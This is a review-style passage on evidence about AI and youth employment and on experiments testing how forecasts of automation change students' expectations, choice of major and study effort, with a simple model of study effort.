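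Statistics Canada was more sceptical. Young Canadians may be finding it harder to get a job, but AI is not necessarily the cause, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The Bank of Canada also saw little sign of a large effect, although its *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* reports signs that some people now find it harder to get work in the occupations most exposed to AI.

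The strongest evidence that little has changed comes from Denmark, where the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard combined surveys about chatbot use with official records of earnings. According to Frank and colleagues' summary, nearly everyone in workplaces that supported chatbots was using them by the second round of surveys, with no measurable effect on earnings. Chatbot users and non-users did earn different amounts, but the difference predated ChatGPT. A researcher with only recent pay data could have mistaken it for an effect of AI.

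The Danish and American results can both be true. A firm can stop hiring beginners while paying its current staff as before, and its earnings records don't include people it never hired.

### Signs of trouble before ChatGPT

Frank and colleagues question whether AI caused the decline. They first used monthly unemployment insurance claims in each US state from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk that a worker in a given occupation would be claiming benefits. That risk is usually between 20% and 80% lower in highly exposed occupations, such as computing, than in less exposed ones, such as construction. This advantage began to shrink sharply in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. The risk in exposed occupations levelled off after the release, though one would expect it to keep rising if AI were the cause.

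Unemployment claims are a poor measure of how graduates are faring, because people who have never had a job often cannot claim. Frank and colleagues therefore also studied about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 entered the jobs most exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier graduates, and were already behind before ChatGPT came out. They were also less likely to enter well-paid jobs in general, which suggests that the graduate job market had weakened more broadly.

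One apparent sign of an AI effect depended on how long researchers could observe each class. Graduates of 2023 and 2024 who entered jobs exposed to AI seemed to have searched longer than their classmates. When Frank and colleagues counted only jobs that began within 12 months of graduation, the class of 2023 had found exposed jobs faster than other jobs, much as graduates did before the pandemic.

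Other changes affected office work in 2022. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back. A tax change made firms deduct the cost of software research, including developers' salaries, over five years instead of all at once. Frank and colleagues do not claim to know which mattered most.

### Why the studies disagree

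Interest rates are the most disputed explanation. When borrowing becomes expensive, firms postpone expansion, and the people they would have hired are often young. After Brynjolfsson and colleagues published the first version of their paper in August 2025, Google economists attributed the decline to interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the fall in the most exposed fifth barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 points. But Frank and colleagues found no additional effect of exposure after ChatGPT once they allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to the Federal Reserve's rate.

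Both methods have weaknesses. Brynjolfsson's team used a measure of interest-rate sensitivity from before 2020 that works best for goods-producing industries, such as construction, so it may miss how higher rates affected offices. Frank's team used the interest rate itself, which rose as AI tools were spreading, so their adjustment could also remove some of AI's effect. The later data count somewhat against interest rates as the explanation, because the gap in the ADP records grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, after rates had stabilised and then fallen.

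The two American teams agree more about timing than their titles suggest. In the ADP data, young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic and started to lose ground after mid-2020. Compared with the least exposed fifth of jobs, the most exposed fifth gained about 13 points and then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the boom, and this reversal was more or less complete by November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards. A return to normal after the pandemic can explain why the decline began before ChatGPT, but not why it continued for more than three years.

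Remote work is a harder alternative explanation to rule out. Managers find it more expensive to train a beginner they rarely see, so firms whose staff work from home have a reason to hire experienced people. Using job advertisements and new hires in four countries, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that remote work explained falling entry-level employment better than AI did. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, note that in that study the jobs people can do remotely overlap heavily with the jobs AI can do, with a correlation of 0.7. In the ADP data, by contrast, most of the decline remains after adjusting for remote work, and it also appears in jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

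The results also depend on whether researchers compare occupations or firms. Brynjolfsson's team compared occupations, so anything else that happened to office jobs can look like an effect of AI. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not avoids this problem, but growing firms may be the first to buy new software. Researchers at the financial company Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs studied nearly 22,000 firms and found that the biggest spenders on AI expanded their workforce by 10.2% over two years, mainly in entry-level roles. Those firms were spending only about $33 a month per employee, and as Steele and Cruz point out, it is doubtful that so little spending caused so much growth. Another team found that, from 2023, junior employment at firms that advertise jobs working with generative AI fell behind junior employment at firms that do not.

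Employers' explanations do not settle whether AI is reducing employment. According to Gizmodo, PwC's global chairman said AI was the reason the accounting firm had dropped plans to hire 100,000 people by 2026. But chief executives would rather tell investors about new technology than about falling sales, and the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) warns that some firms blame AI for redundancies they would have made anyway.

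There is fairly good evidence that employers have become less willing to hire beginners for jobs exposed to AI, especially in large American firms and in France. The evidence that AI is the main reason is weaker. AI probably accounts for some of the decline since 2023, because the gap has continued to grow, follows the kind of AI use one would expect, and is widest in the American states where people use Claude most. But nobody has yet convincingly separated AI's effect from the effects of remote work or a generally poor market for graduates.

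### Whether the skills still pay

Pay has changed much less than hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base salary growth between occupations more and less exposed to AI, at any age. They checked new recruits separately, because average pay can stay high when a firm stops hiring lower-paid beginners. Starting pay for young people showed no clear relationship with exposure either. However, base salary excludes bonuses, overtime and company shares, which matter most in highly exposed professions such as finance and software.

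Wages often respond slowly, so this may not last. But even in the long run, AI might not change average pay, because rises in some jobs could offset falls in others. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that the effect on pay depends on which part of a job a machine takes over. If software does a bookkeeper's data entry, the difficult part remains, so fewer people can do the job and it pays more. If software does the difficult part instead, more people can do the job and pay falls.

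Frank and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether the skills themselves have lost value. They compared the content of 3 million course syllabuses with lists of tasks that AI can do, and matched the results to graduates' first jobs. After ChatGPT's release, graduates whose courses covered more of these tasks found work slightly sooner, and earned slightly more in occupations highly exposed to AI. If AI had made those skills worthless, these graduates should have done worse.

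These advantages are tiny. The syllabuses date from 2017 or earlier, the salaries are estimates by Revelio Labs, and students who choose demanding technical courses may differ from others in ways that employers value. The study is reasonable evidence that learning to write or program has not become useless, but weak evidence that it has become more valuable.

In the same data, graduates who entered occupations more exposed to AI started on noticeably higher pay than similar graduates elsewhere before ChatGPT's release. Afterwards this advantage was about 70% smaller. Courses in exposed skills still seem to help graduates, even though the jobs they traditionally lead to have lost much of their starting pay advantage.

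A student should also consider the chance of getting the job, because the return to education can fall even when salaries are stable. Suppose a qualification leads to work paying $10,000 a year more than the alternative, and 80 of every 100 graduates get it. On average the qualification is worth $8,000 a year. If employers then cut recruitment so that only 60 find such work, the average falls to $6,000, even though salaries have not changed.

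The usual measure of that return is the graduate premium, the difference between the average pay of people with and without degrees. It would be slow to reveal a problem, because most working graduates began their careers long before ChatGPT, and nobody can yet observe the lifetime earnings of someone who graduated in 2023. Unemployment among recent graduates reacts sooner. Frank and colleagues note that it has been higher in computer science and related subjects than in many other fields, but this does not show whether the cause was AI or the technology industry's earlier hiring spree.

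### Seven ways of measuring exposure

Most of these studies depend on a score for each occupation's exposure to AI. Researchers usually start from O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks, activities and abilities involved in each occupation. They rate how well AI could handle each item, then combine the ratings into a score for the whole occupation. Both Brynjolfsson's and Frank's teams relied mainly on ratings by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who asked people and GPT-4 whether a 2023 language model could help complete a task in half the time without loss of quality.

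Steele and Cruz compared seven such scores, including their own, and found that the scores ranked occupations very differently. The table shows the two most exposed occupations on six of them. The seventh, which two Anthropic economists based on the use of Claude, closely resembles Steele and Cruz's own.

| Year | What the score measures | Most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Probability of full automation, predicted from 70 hand-labelled jobs | Telemarketer, insurance underwriter |
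| 2018 | Ratings of work activities by online workers, on 23 criteria | Mechanical drafter, mortician |
| 2020 | Overlap between the titles of AI patents and descriptions of tasks | Wastewater treatment operator, civil engineering technician |
| 2021 | Survey answers on whether ten uses of AI apply to 52 human abilities | Genetic counsellor, financial examiner |
| 2024 | Share of a job that a language model could automate, as rated by GPT-4 | Telephone operator, telemarketer |
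| 2026 | Requests that people made to Claude and ChatGPT in 2025 | Database warehouse specialist, business intelligence analyst |

The rankings differ partly because they measure different things. Inventors patent machines and instruments more readily than chatbot software, so a score based on patents places engineering jobs near the top. A score based on verbal abilities rates lawyers and teachers as highly exposed. The 2018 criteria treated tasks with serious consequences as unsuitable for machines, but more recent scores do not.

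Even scores that use real data require guesswork. Steele and Cruz assumed that AI could do 80% of each of the tasks people most often gave Claude, and 5% of each task for which they found no requests, a group that made up roughly 85% of all tasks. Someone who chose 60% and 1% would get different scores from the same data. Jobs that involve helping people also get the highest exposure scores, largely because teachers ask Claude for lesson plans, although teachers who plan lessons faster still have to teach them.

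These choices can reverse the advice a student receives. In the 2017 ranking, low-paid jobs are the most exposed, which would be a reason to train for a well-paid office profession. In the four most recent rankings, exposure rises with salary, so the same profession looks risky.

Steele and Cruz handle the disagreement by averaging five scores. By this measure, the jobs that best combine good pay with low exposure are in healthcare, including medicine, nursing and pharmacy. Many skilled trades also do well. Finance, computing, engineering and law pay well but have above-average exposure. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any one team's odd assumption, but it cannot correct a mistake that all the teams share. Chatbot requests, for instance, are no guide to how soon a robot might be able to fit a pipe. The data on requests to Claude also date from August 2025, before Claude became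 much better at programming on its own in early 2026.

A list of "AI-proof" subjects would require even more certainty. Exposure scores describe occupations, and a degree in biology or history can lead to dozens of them. A low score means that AI can currently do few of a job's tasks. It does not measure how many other people will want the job after reading the same list. Steele and Cruz stress that high exposure need not mean lower demand, and suggest that exposed careers may suit people who like change.

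### What a student can infer about 2030

On this evidence, a student in late 2026 could reasonably expect a harder search for a first job in software, customer service or office work than graduates had in 2019. They would have much less reason to expect low pay once hired or to think the skills had become useless, so giving up on learning to program or write would be an overreaction. Since employment has held up for experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI, an internship or part-time job in the field may be more valuable than it used to be, though no study here tested that.

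The evidence is far less useful for judging Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs by around 2030. The DG Trésor concluded in June 2026 that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time had passed and firms' use of it was still modest. In a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais found that two-thirds of those with at least 20 employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions. The firms expected a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, but they could not know what AI would be able to do by then.

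Long experience with a technology can also mislead. The number of bank tellers in the United States grew between 1975 and 2010 even as banks installed cash machines, because the machines made branches cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Economists often cite this as proof that automation can create jobs. Someone choosing a career in 2010 would have had 35 years of reassuring figures, but Steele and Cruz add that teller jobs then fell by two-thirds after customers began banking on their phones.

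Extending the current trend does not help much either, because there is no particular reason to expect a steady rate. The gap for young American workers widened by about four points between July 2025 and June 2026. If it kept widening at that rate, it would reach roughly 35% by mid-2030. That would be a serious problem for graduates, though still well short of half of entry-level jobs disappearing, since part of the gap comes from growth elsewhere. But hiring could recover if remote work or a weak economy turns out to be the main cause, or fall much faster if employers start using abilities AI already has.

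## What happens when students are told about AI and jobs

Few students read studies of payroll records, so what they expect from a skill may depend more on the last forecast they saw. Researchers can measure the effect of such forecasts with an information experiment, in which they randomly assign people to receive different facts or stories and then compare their beliefs and choices. If the groups are large, they differ on average only in what they read, so the reading probably explains any later difference between them. Comparing students who follow AI news with students who don't would not reveal this effect, because students who already worry about finding work may follow the news more closely.

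The experiments completed so far test whether a message about AI and jobs changes what students expect to earn or what they would like to learn. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that measures how hard students work after hearing that AI threatens their jobs.

### Two texts about ChatGPT

In May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release, *ChatGPT and the Labor Market* (Huseynov, 2023) tested how US students reacted to opposing accounts of AI and work. The idea came from conversations with undergraduates at Auburn University in Alabama, who often brought up worries about future jobs. The experiment ran online with 716 students recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their grades averaged almost 3.5 out of 4, and 35% were studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM).

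The students first read that the median starting salary for US graduates was $59,600. They estimated the chance that they would start on more than that, the chance that a typical student in their major would, and the salary they expected. About half then read an optimistic excerpt adapted from an article in MIT Technology Review, and the rest read a pessimistic one. According to the optimistic excerpt, AI would be a powerful tool for many workers and would boost the economy. According to the pessimistic one, companies would replace well-paid office jobs and send the people who had held them into worse-paid service work. Everyone then answered the three questions again.

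After the pessimistic text, students' estimates of their own chance of earning more than $59,600 fell by an average of about 10%, which would take a student from 60% to 54%. Their estimates for a typical student in their major fell by about 8%. The optimistic text did not raise students' estimates of their own chances, which fell by about 4%, although this change was not statistically significant, according to the blog post *Good news, bad news, and students' views about the impact of ChatGPT* (2025).

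The optimistic text was less positive than its label suggests. Both texts opened with a paragraph about AI taking over writing, graphics and data analysis, and both discussed whether it would make inequality worse. The optimistic one added that AI might help the least skilled workers most and so narrow the gap between employees. That is not obviously good news for a student with high grades who expects to earn more than other graduates.

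Students' expected salaries did not change after they read either text. Huseynov suggests that students did not know how to estimate the effect of AI developments on their own pay. They may also have become less certain about their pay while still expecting the same amount on average. A student who expects $65,000, give or take $5,000, is almost sure to earn more than $59,600. If the student now thinks anything from $45,000 to $85,000 is possible, the chance of earning more than $59,600 drops, even though the expected salary is still $65,000. The salary question also assumed that the student would find a job, so a student who now feared unemployment could have given the same answer as before.

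The experiment had no group that read nothing about AI. People sometimes change an answer when asked the same question again a few minutes later, so the falls of 10% and 4% may not be entirely due to the texts. Only the difference between the two groups, about 6% of the original estimate, comes from a randomized comparison. That difference is good evidence that the gloomy text left students less confident than the hopeful one did, but not that either text made them less confident than reading nothing would have.

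The median participant finished in about four minutes, so the results don't show whether the effect lasted until the next day. They also don't show whether anyone studied less. The trial's registration, *AI and Labor Market* (2023), lists beliefs about earnings as the only main outcome. At the time, about half the participants had never used ChatGPT or used it only a few times a year. Students in 2026 have heard such forecasts for years, so one more excerpt might affect them less.

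### The weight on good and bad news

Huseynov also compared the students with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the same rule that gave the answers in the earlier example of the expert and the salesman. The comparison uses odds, the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A 60% chance means odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The natural logarithm of the odds is called the logit. In this notation, the equation for a student's new estimate is:

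After the optimistic text: logit(new) = δ × logit(old) + βG × ln(q / (1 − q))

After the pessimistic text: logit(new) = δ × logit(old) − βB × ln(q / (1 − q))

The student's new belief is the old belief plus an adjustment up or down based on the text. The number δ is the share of the old belief that the student keeps, and q is the reliability of the text. The weights βG and βB measure how strongly the student responds to good and bad news. For an ideal reasoner, δ and both weights equal 1. A student with a weight of 0 ignores that kind of news, and one with a weight between 0 and 1 adjusts in the right direction but too little.

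Before reading, the students saw that a fact-checking organisation had given the magazine a score of 76%, so Huseynov set q at 0.76. The estimated weights were 0.29 on good news and 0.74 on bad news, and δ was 0.93. An ideal reasoner who started at 60% would move to 83% after the optimistic text or 32% after the pessimistic one. A student with the estimated weights would move to 67% or 38%, reacting about three times as much to bad news as to good.

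Students outside STEM had the most lopsided reaction, with weights of 0.27 on good news and 0.86 on bad. STEM students' weights were 0.38 and 0.49, a difference that could be due to chance. Above-average and below-average students gave the same weights, so the pattern was not confined to those who were struggling. Women and other students who were not men gave much less weight to good news than men did (0.23 against 0.43) and slightly less to bad news (0.68 against 0.74), although Huseynov reports that they reacted more to bad news.

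These weights look more precise than they are. The equation covers only the 476 students who moved in the expected direction or did not move, leaving out the 240 who became more confident after the pessimistic text or less confident after the optimistic one. Logits also exaggerate changes near certainty. Huseynov replaced answers of 100% with 99.999%, so a student who went from 100% to 95% counts as having moved about 35 times as far as one who went from 60% to 54%. A few such answers could strongly influence the weights. This may partly explain why the equation predicts a fall from 60% to 38% when the average fall was much smaller.

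The 76% score is also a problem, because it measures how well-sourced and informative the magazine is, not how often its predictions about work come true. A different value might make the students look closer to the ideal reasoner or further from it, but the imbalance between good and bad news would remain, since the same figure multiplies both weights. However, if students tend to become a little less confident whenever they reconsider, that drift would look like extra sensitivity to bad news. Huseynov could not measure this drift because the study had no group that read nothing.

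A forecast's deadline may matter less than its tone. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports that in March 2024, researchers told randomly chosen Americans that AI capable of replacing workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People who heard it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who heard a distant date. The political scientist Anil Menon, one of the researchers, called such beliefs "stubborn". If students are similar, the difference between Suleyman's 18 months and Amodei's five years may affect them less than expected.

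### Employers and workers who heard similar news

News of automation can also lead people to invest more in skills. In the German experiment on tax advisers, *Beliefs about Bots*, 1,736 respondents estimated what percentage of the main tasks in four tax occupations a computer could already do. A control group then saw only its own estimates, while the others also saw some of the official estimates, such as 100% for tax clerks and 62% for tax advisers. Almost everyone had guessed too low for clerks. Seeing the official estimates increased the proportion of firms planning further training for their staff by about five percentage points, from 76%. The experiment did not establish how much firms went on to spend on training.

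Firms did not change their plans to hire or dismiss people, and they posted no fewer vacancies than before. Some respondents said they still wanted clerks, even though software could supposedly do all of a clerk's work, because clients value confidentiality and a personal explanation. They added that some clients still hand over a box of receipts at the end of the year.

The news raised the firms' expected profit growth by 2.6 percentage points but expected wage growth by only 0.3, so an employer who pays for a course expects to keep most of the benefit. A student pays for the training and depends on an employer to reward it. The news made employers want more training, but it could make training less attractive to students if they knew how little of the gain these firms planned to pass on.

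Workers are a closer comparison, because they usually have to give up some of their own time to train. *Beliefs about Bots* cites two earlier experiments on them. Lergetporer and colleagues found that telling workers how much of their occupation machines could do increased their willingness to take further training by around five percentage points. But Golin and Rauh found that information about automation had little effect on people's intentions to retrain.

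Hobson's *Is AI Prompting a Creative Renaissance* describes research by Monica Gamez-Djokic, Adam Waytz and Maryam Kouchaki on the value people place on creativity when AI threatens their work. In one experiment, 145 STEM undergraduates chose three training seminars from a list of three creative and three technical ones. Students who had read that they might have to compete with AI chose an average of 1.8 creative seminars, compared with 1.3 among students who had read nothing about the labour market.

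Every student had to choose exactly three hypothetical seminars, however much or little they wanted to learn. The experiment could therefore detect a move from programming to design, but not a loss of interest in learning.

### Trials that began in 2026

Several teams registered larger trials in 2026, publicly stating what they plan to do and measure, which makes it harder for them to report only the results they like. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice* (Cullen et al., 2026) is the largest in Denmark. At Michigan State University, Chuan et al. (2026) plan to follow undergraduates for up to ten years in *Adapting to AI*. Huang, Mao and Shi (2026) are working with schools in China on *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices*. None of the three teams appears to have published results by early December 2026.

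| Trial | Participants | What the researchers tell them | Comparison group | Behaviour they can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen et al. | Danes over 18 who are finishing high school or left within the past three years; over 100,000 invitations | AI will improve job opportunities, or AI will worsen them | The group that gets the opposite message | Possibly applications, enrolment and field of study |
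| Chuan et al. | About 3,000 undergraduates | How exposed different occupations are to AI | Students who see the same occupations without the AI content | Courses, majors, graduation and later jobs |
| Huang and colleagues | About 1,500 pupils in 40 classrooms | How AI may affect tasks, occupations and the choice of a major | Classrooms that get general advice on majors | None, only survey answers |

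The first part of the Danish trial comes close to testing the public argument, because it randomly assigns school-leavers to a hopeful or a discouraging account. But it has no group that gets neither account, so it will have the same problem as Huseynov's trial. If the two groups differ, the researchers won't know whether the discouraging account put people off or the hopeful one attracted them.

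The second part does have a control group. The researchers ask each participant for two fields they are considering, such as gardening and economics, then tell half the participants how much of the work in each field AI can already do by itself. If Cullen et al. manage to link the answers to official records, they could see whether people who said they now preferred gardening applied for it, and whether fewer people enrolled at all. The records would not show how hard those who enrolled worked.

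In the Chinese trial, the researchers will ask pupils about their intended majors before and after they read the material, and about their anxiety over careers and AI. They will count how many pupils change their first choice, so a move from accounting to medicine will count the same as the reverse. The trial can detect changes in pupils' plans but not in their effort.

Chuan et al. are the most likely to detect a change in effort, though only indirectly. A discouraged student might take fewer courses, avoid difficult ones, graduate late or leave. The university's records could show all of these, but each can have other causes, such as a part-time job. If a student kept the same timetable but read half as much, the records might not show it.

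The Michigan design deals well with the other weakness of the 2023 experiment. The treatment group explores a chart that ranks occupations by exposure to AI and can question a chatbot about it. The control group gets a chart of the same occupations sorted by first letter and a chatbot for ordinary career advice. Both groups spend time thinking about careers, so a difference between them should come from the information about AI. However, the AI exposure chart may reassure some students.

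Even a trial with 3,000 students could be too small. The registration says the researchers expect to detect effects as small as 0.072 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much students normally differ from one another). By the usual formula, a trial with two groups of 1,500 can reliably detect an effect of about 0.10, and detecting one of 0.072 would take 3,000 students in each group.

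Suppose, with invented figures, that five of every 100 students who see a message cut their study time by ten hours a week and the rest change nothing. The average falls by half an hour. If weekly study time has a standard deviation of ten hours, that is an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 6,300 students in each group to detect it reliably. The Danish researchers might recruit that many, but they do not plan to measure study time.

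These trials also estimate the effect of one extra message on people who have already heard many. Students in the Michigan control group will keep reading about AI for years after they see the alphabetical chart. A small difference between the groups would not prove that years of public forecasts had little influence, because both groups would have heard those forecasts.

Other trials registered in 2026 mostly measure students' intentions, not what they go on to do. *Information intervention on „AI use in occupations“ and occupational interest* (Backes-Gellner, Palffy and Theiler, 2026) asks Swiss adolescents whether they would apply for hypothetical apprenticeships that differ in how much the work involves AI. In *How Much Are AI Chatbots Worth to Students* (Benedetti and Blasco, 2026), students learn what AI skills are worth to employers, then report their anxiety about employment and their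 interest in AI training. *Career Choices under Incomplete Information*, a German project that will run until 2031, is telling students about the demand for workers in their field.

Yang, Zhu and Zhu (2023), in *AI and Labour Market Expectations*, planned to show 2,160 vocational students in China a neutral video about language models, a longer one with workplace examples, or one unrelated to AI. Data collection ended in June 2024, but the registry entry listed no paper when it was last updated in December 2025. The main outcome was how likely students thought they were to choose a career that relies heavily on AI, so even published results would be weak evidence about effort.

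### Messages that changed performance

The completed study that comes closest to testing effort used a message about pay, not AI. In *Wage expectations and access to healthcare occupations*, Bernhofer, Fedele and Tonin (2025) studied 362 applicants in northern Italy preparing for admission tests in medicine, nursing and other health professions between 2018 and 2020. The applicants guessed the starting wage in the job they wanted. About four weeks before the test, a randomly chosen half received an email with the correct figure, which for a nurse or physiotherapist was €1,600 a month after tax.

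Three-quarters of the applicants had guessed too low. The email was good news for them and raised their scores by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale, or 0.26 standard deviations. That is a large effect for one email to people who had already chosen the profession and taken a preparatory course. Those who had guessed lowest improved most.

The email was bad news for applicants who had guessed too high, so their results are the better guide to the effect of a gloomy forecast. Their average score was 60 if they received it and 66 if they did not. But the researchers could analyse scores for only 80 of these applicants, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference was largest among applicants who had given less to charity in an earlier part of the study. This fits the idea that bad news about money does less harm to students who have another reason to learn, but the evidence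 is weak because so few people were involved.

Bernhofer and colleagues did not record study time, so the higher scores may reflect longer hours, better concentration or less anxiety. Applicants to medicine also reported their own scores. The email contained a fact about current pay from the region's main health employer, whereas an automation forecast is a disputed claim about the future. Students have more reason to ignore the forecast, so a message about AI would probably have an effect smaller than 0.26 standard deviations.

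Information about jobs can also change what students aim for. De Koning, Dur and Fouarge (2026), in *Correcting Beliefs about Job Opportunities and Wages*, told Dutch pupils about job opportunities and hourly pay in occupations that interested them. The experiment covered 28,186 pupils in 243 schools. The pupils' beliefs became more accurate, and their preferences shifted to occupations with better prospects. A pupil who hears that one job is disappearing may likewise choose another to work towards.

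*The impact of artificial intelligence perception on university students' academic engagement*, a survey of university students, found lower engagement among those who scored higher on a measure of how they perceived AI. Lower motivation accounted for part of the link. The students were not randomly assigned a message about AI, so the cause could also run the other way. Students who have already lost interest in their course may find it easier to believe that AI has made it pointless.

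One recent experiment randomly assigned people a message about AI and measured their effort, although the message was not about jobs. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, showed people identical creative work and told them that either a human or an AI had produced it. People who believed it came from AI found the task less meaningful and were less willing to contribute a slogan of their own. According to Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work*, 26% of participants wrote a slogan, and the difference between the groups was about 13% of the baseline.

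Researchers could adapt this method to automation forecasts without waiting for university records. They could give students a forecast, offer them an optional exercise in their own subject, and record how long each student worked on it. A second exercise a few weeks later, done without AI tools, would show whether any loss of effort had lasted.

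## How expected automation changes the reward for studying

Students who believe that AI will take over accounting may have less reason to study it. How much less depends on what they expect accountants to earn afterwards, how likely they think the change is, and what else they get out of the subject. Economists usually start from Gary Becker's 1964 theory of human capital, in which a student weighs the cost of learning against later wages. In 1967 Yoram Ben-Porath extended the theory to a whole working life, arguing that people should do most of their learning when they are young because they have more years left to use it.

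### A model of one student's effort

The same reasoning applies to how hard a student works. Suppose a student chooses an amount of effort, e, to make this expression as large as possible:

e[(1 − p)w + pa + v] − ce²/2

The student believes that AI will automate the skill with probability p. Each unit of effort produces one unit of skill, which pays w if the skill isn't automated and a if it is. Each unit of effort also brings enjoyment worth v. The last term is the cost of effort, and c sets how steeply that cost rises. If c is 10, the first unit of effort costs 5 and the tenth costs 95, because by then the student is giving up sleep and time with friends.

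The student should stop when a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in. It brings in (1 − p)w + pa + v and costs ce, so the best effort is:

e = [(1 − p)w + pa + v] / c

The table shows what happens when a student's estimate of the chance of automation rises from 10% to 50%. In every row, w is 100 and c is 10.

| What the student expects | a | v | Best effort at 10% | Best effort at 50% | Change |
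|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI substitutes for the skill | 20 | 0 | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| AI complements the skill | 130 | 0 | 10.3 | 11.5 | +12% |
| AI substitutes, but the student enjoys the subject | 20 | 60 | 15.2 | 12.0 | −21% |

Whether effort rises or falls depends only on whether a is above or below w.

Both students cut their effort by 3.2 units. The percentage drop is smaller for the student who likes the subject only because that student starts from a higher level. The model also assumes that enjoyment (v) stays fixed, although a forecast might reduce it, and ignores the possibility that students will use an AI tool to do their coursework.

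Kuhle (2026), in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans*, notes that Becker, Ben-Porath and many later theorists assumed diminishing returns, meaning that each extra amount of study adds less than the one before. Here, the increasing burden of effort limits how much a student studies, as diminishing returns do in those models. Without it, a student whose skill earned any pay would never stop studying.

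The number *a* stands for pay, which may not rise even if AI makes workers more productive. The German tax firms in *Beliefs about Bots* expected automation to raise their profits far more than the wages they paid. A student who expects employers like these should set *a* close to *w*, even if the software is very useful.

### Do beliefs about pay change schooling?

The best evidence that students respond to expected earnings comes from the Dominican Republic. For *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling* (2010), Jensen surveyed 2,250 boys at 150 schools in 2001, during their last year of compulsory education. Men who had finished secondary school earned about 1,300 pesos a month more than men who had only finished primary school, a difference of 41%. The boys expected a difference of only 329 pesos, and 42% of them expected none. With future earnings discounted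 by 5% a year, the boys' estimates implied that leaving school was worth 11% more over a lifetime than staying, even without fees.

At half the schools, chosen at random, interviewers told the boys the real figures. A few months later, these boys expected secondary school to pay 366 pesos more than boys at the other schools did. Over the next four years they completed an average of 0.20 more years of school. Boys from the better-off half of households gained 0.33 years. The poorer half gained almost nothing even though their beliefs had changed just as much, probably because their families could not pay for more schooling.

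Beliefs changed mainly because the boys lowered their estimate of what they would earn without secondary school, while hardly raising their estimate of what they would earn with it. This widened the expected gap in earnings and also meant they expected to give up less by staying in class.

An automation forecast can likewise change the pay a student expects both with and without a degree. Suleyman's forecast covers people who work at a computer, so a student who believes it might expect lawyers to earn less and plumbers to earn the same, which reduces the expected reward for a law degree. A student who thinks robots will soon do the plumbing as well may expect lower pay in both careers, and the pay gap between them could stay the same or grow.

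Jensen's experiment shows that a few sentences about pay can affect behaviour years later, but it tested only the effect of good news, on boys who knew very little about wages. It measured years of schooling rather than effort. Differences in the boys' expectations also explained only 1–2% of the variation in how much schooling they later completed.

There is also some evidence for the complementary case. Jensen (2014) lists several studies from India in which schooling increased after new technology or new employers began to reward it. When call centres opened in Bangalore, for instance, enrolment rose by seven to eight percentage points among both boys and girls. Forecasts that AI will create jobs may have a weaker effect, because a prediction is much less convincing than a nearby call centre that is already hiring.

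### How much pay matters to college students

American college students seem to respond much less to pay, at least when they choose a subject. *Determinants of College Major Choice* (Wiswall and Zafar, 2011) analysed answers from 488 students surveyed at New York University in 2010. The students estimated what they would earn at different ages with a degree in each of several groups of subjects, and how likely they were to graduate in each. They then saw what American graduates in those subjects earned, and answered again. Many had been badly wrong about graduates' pay. On average, the students had overestimated the pay of women with degrees in economics or business by 31%.

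Before the students saw the real figures, those who expected 1% more pay in a subject, relative to the humanities, had 1.6% higher odds of choosing it. But people who like a subject also tend to expect to do well in it, so this comparison mixes the effect of expected pay with the effect of taste. Wiswall and Zafar also looked at how each student's answers changed after seeing the figures. In that comparison, a 1% rise in expected pay was associated with only a 0.15% rise in the odds, which could be due to chance. When they left out students who had changed their expected pay by more than $50,000, the rise in the odds was 0.28% and statistically significant.

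If a forecast convinces a student that accountants will earn 20% less than she thought, her odds of choosing accounting fall by about 30% under the first estimate and about 3% under the second. Wiswall and Zafar concluded that taste, which corresponds roughly to v in the model, was the main influence on the choice of subject. First- and second-year students responded more strongly to expected earnings than the sample as a whole, probably because changing subject is easier for them.

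Pay may still affect effort more than it affects choice of field. Changing from accounting to history means new classmates, new teachers and perhaps an extra year of fees, whereas a student can study an hour less on any evening with no immediate consequence. The Italian applicants whose test scores rose after an email about wages had already chosen to apply to health professions.

### Pay or the chance of a job

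Students may care more about whether they will find work than about how much it pays. In autumn 2021, Ersoy and Speer gave first-year students at Loyola Marymount University in Los Angeles seven sets of facts about eight groups of majors, in random order (*Opening the Black Box of College Major Choice*, 2022). After each set, 259 students restated how likely they were to graduate in each group. The facts about employment and earnings changed their answers the most.

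Ersoy and Speer then separated the effects of earnings and employment prospects by comparing how each student's beliefs and choices had changed. In an early version of their study, they wrote that better employment prospects attracted students to a major, "while earnings information has no effect." One explanation is that the students knew less about employment than about earnings. Their estimates of future earnings were about right on average, although wrong for particular majors. But they put their chance of having a job straight after graduation at 50%, and the figure they later saw was 66%.

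Berry and Coffman (2012) found that survey respondents judged quite accurately how wages rise with schooling, but greatly underestimated how likely educated people were to have work.

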